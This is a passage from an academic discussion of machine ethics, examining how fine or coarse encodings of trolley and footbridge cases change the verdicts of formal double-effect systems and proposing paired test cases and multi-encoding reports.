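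Someone who follows Fitzpatrick would say that the man's position is separate from his death, but that the crushing of his body is not. An encoding that separates the crushing from the death therefore treats one state of affairs as two linked by a causal law. On this view, the verdict changes because the new encoding is wrong, not because the program is defective.

Quinn, Mikhail and Pruss can all accept the test, because each objects to something about the collision: that it involves the man, commits battery on him or puts him in grave danger. Separating the death from the collision leaves that objection in place. A rule that verdicts must survive splitting therefore favours their views over the constitution criterion before anyone has argued for them. It also favours Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's removal of the victim, which forbids the push at almost any level of detail but also forbids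 Ana's injection, so a bad criterion can easily satisfy the rule.

### Several encodings and better test cases

If no encoding is neutral, a system could at least show how its verdict depends on the encoding. It could report that the push is impermissible if the collision and the death are one fact, or if the collision is bad in itself, and permissible if they are separate and the collision is morally neutral. Readers would then see what the dispute is about. HERA can hold several models at once, so it could support such a report if it listed the verdicts separately, since a single degree of belief of 0.5 would hide the reason for the uncertainty.

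A robot that must act also needs a rule for when the encodings disagree. If it acts only when every encoding permits the action, one merged encoding is enough to stop it from throwing the switch. If it needs permission from only one, a split encoding is enough to let it push someone in front of the trolley. Someone would also have to choose the set of encodings in advance, so this remedy works better for a system that advises people than for one that acts alone.

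Better test cases would help whatever the purpose. Some should be pairs that differ only in grain, such as the fused and split encodings of the footbridge with a label of 0 on the push. These have the same events and outcomes, and a designer should say beforehand whether the verdict should change and why. Researchers could put the same question to human participants, using one story in which the man dies as his body stops the trolley and another in which he stops it and dies a minute later. If people judged the two alike, a model whose verdict depended on that minute would describe their judgment poorly.

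Another kind of pair of cases should keep the contact and outcome the same but change the victim's role. In a new example, the man on the footbridge is standing in front of an emergency brake. The agent shoves him aside to reach it, and he falls to his death on an empty stretch of track. As in the ordinary push, the agent touches him, one person dies and five live. But here the brake stops the trolley instead of the man's body, and the agent would have preferred to find nobody there.

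The systems that agreed on the switch and the push disagree about this case. If the modeller records the pulling of the brake in a formula that does not mention the man, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test permits the shove, because the brake still works when the test deletes him. Mikhail's rule forbids it, because an unwanted shove is an offensive contact that causes harm and that the agent uses as a means. Quinn's definition probably forbids it too, since the agent deliberately moves the man to clear his own path and the man dies from being moved.

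Tests like these would matter even more if a language model wrote the encodings. In *Principles2Plan* the language model drafts rules and a person supplies the facts. A system that also extracted the facts from a written story would have to rely on the wording to decide how finely to divide events. De Freitas, DeScioli and colleagues found in *Kill or die* that people describe direct harm in trolley cases with a single verb ("Adam killed the man") and indirect harm with a longer construction ("Adam caused the man to die"), and that these choices mirror their judgments of how wrong the act is. The single verb suggests encoding one fact rather than the cause and separate effect suggested by the longer phrase. A story told by someone who already condemns the push could therefore lead the system to the fused encoding, under which the push is forbidden.

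Asking the language model directly for a verdict on the switch and the push would not reveal this, because the standard cases and their usual answers appear throughout the text such models are trained on. It would be more informative to give the model an unfamiliar case in both wordings, compare the facts it writes down for each, and run the same means test on both sets of facts.
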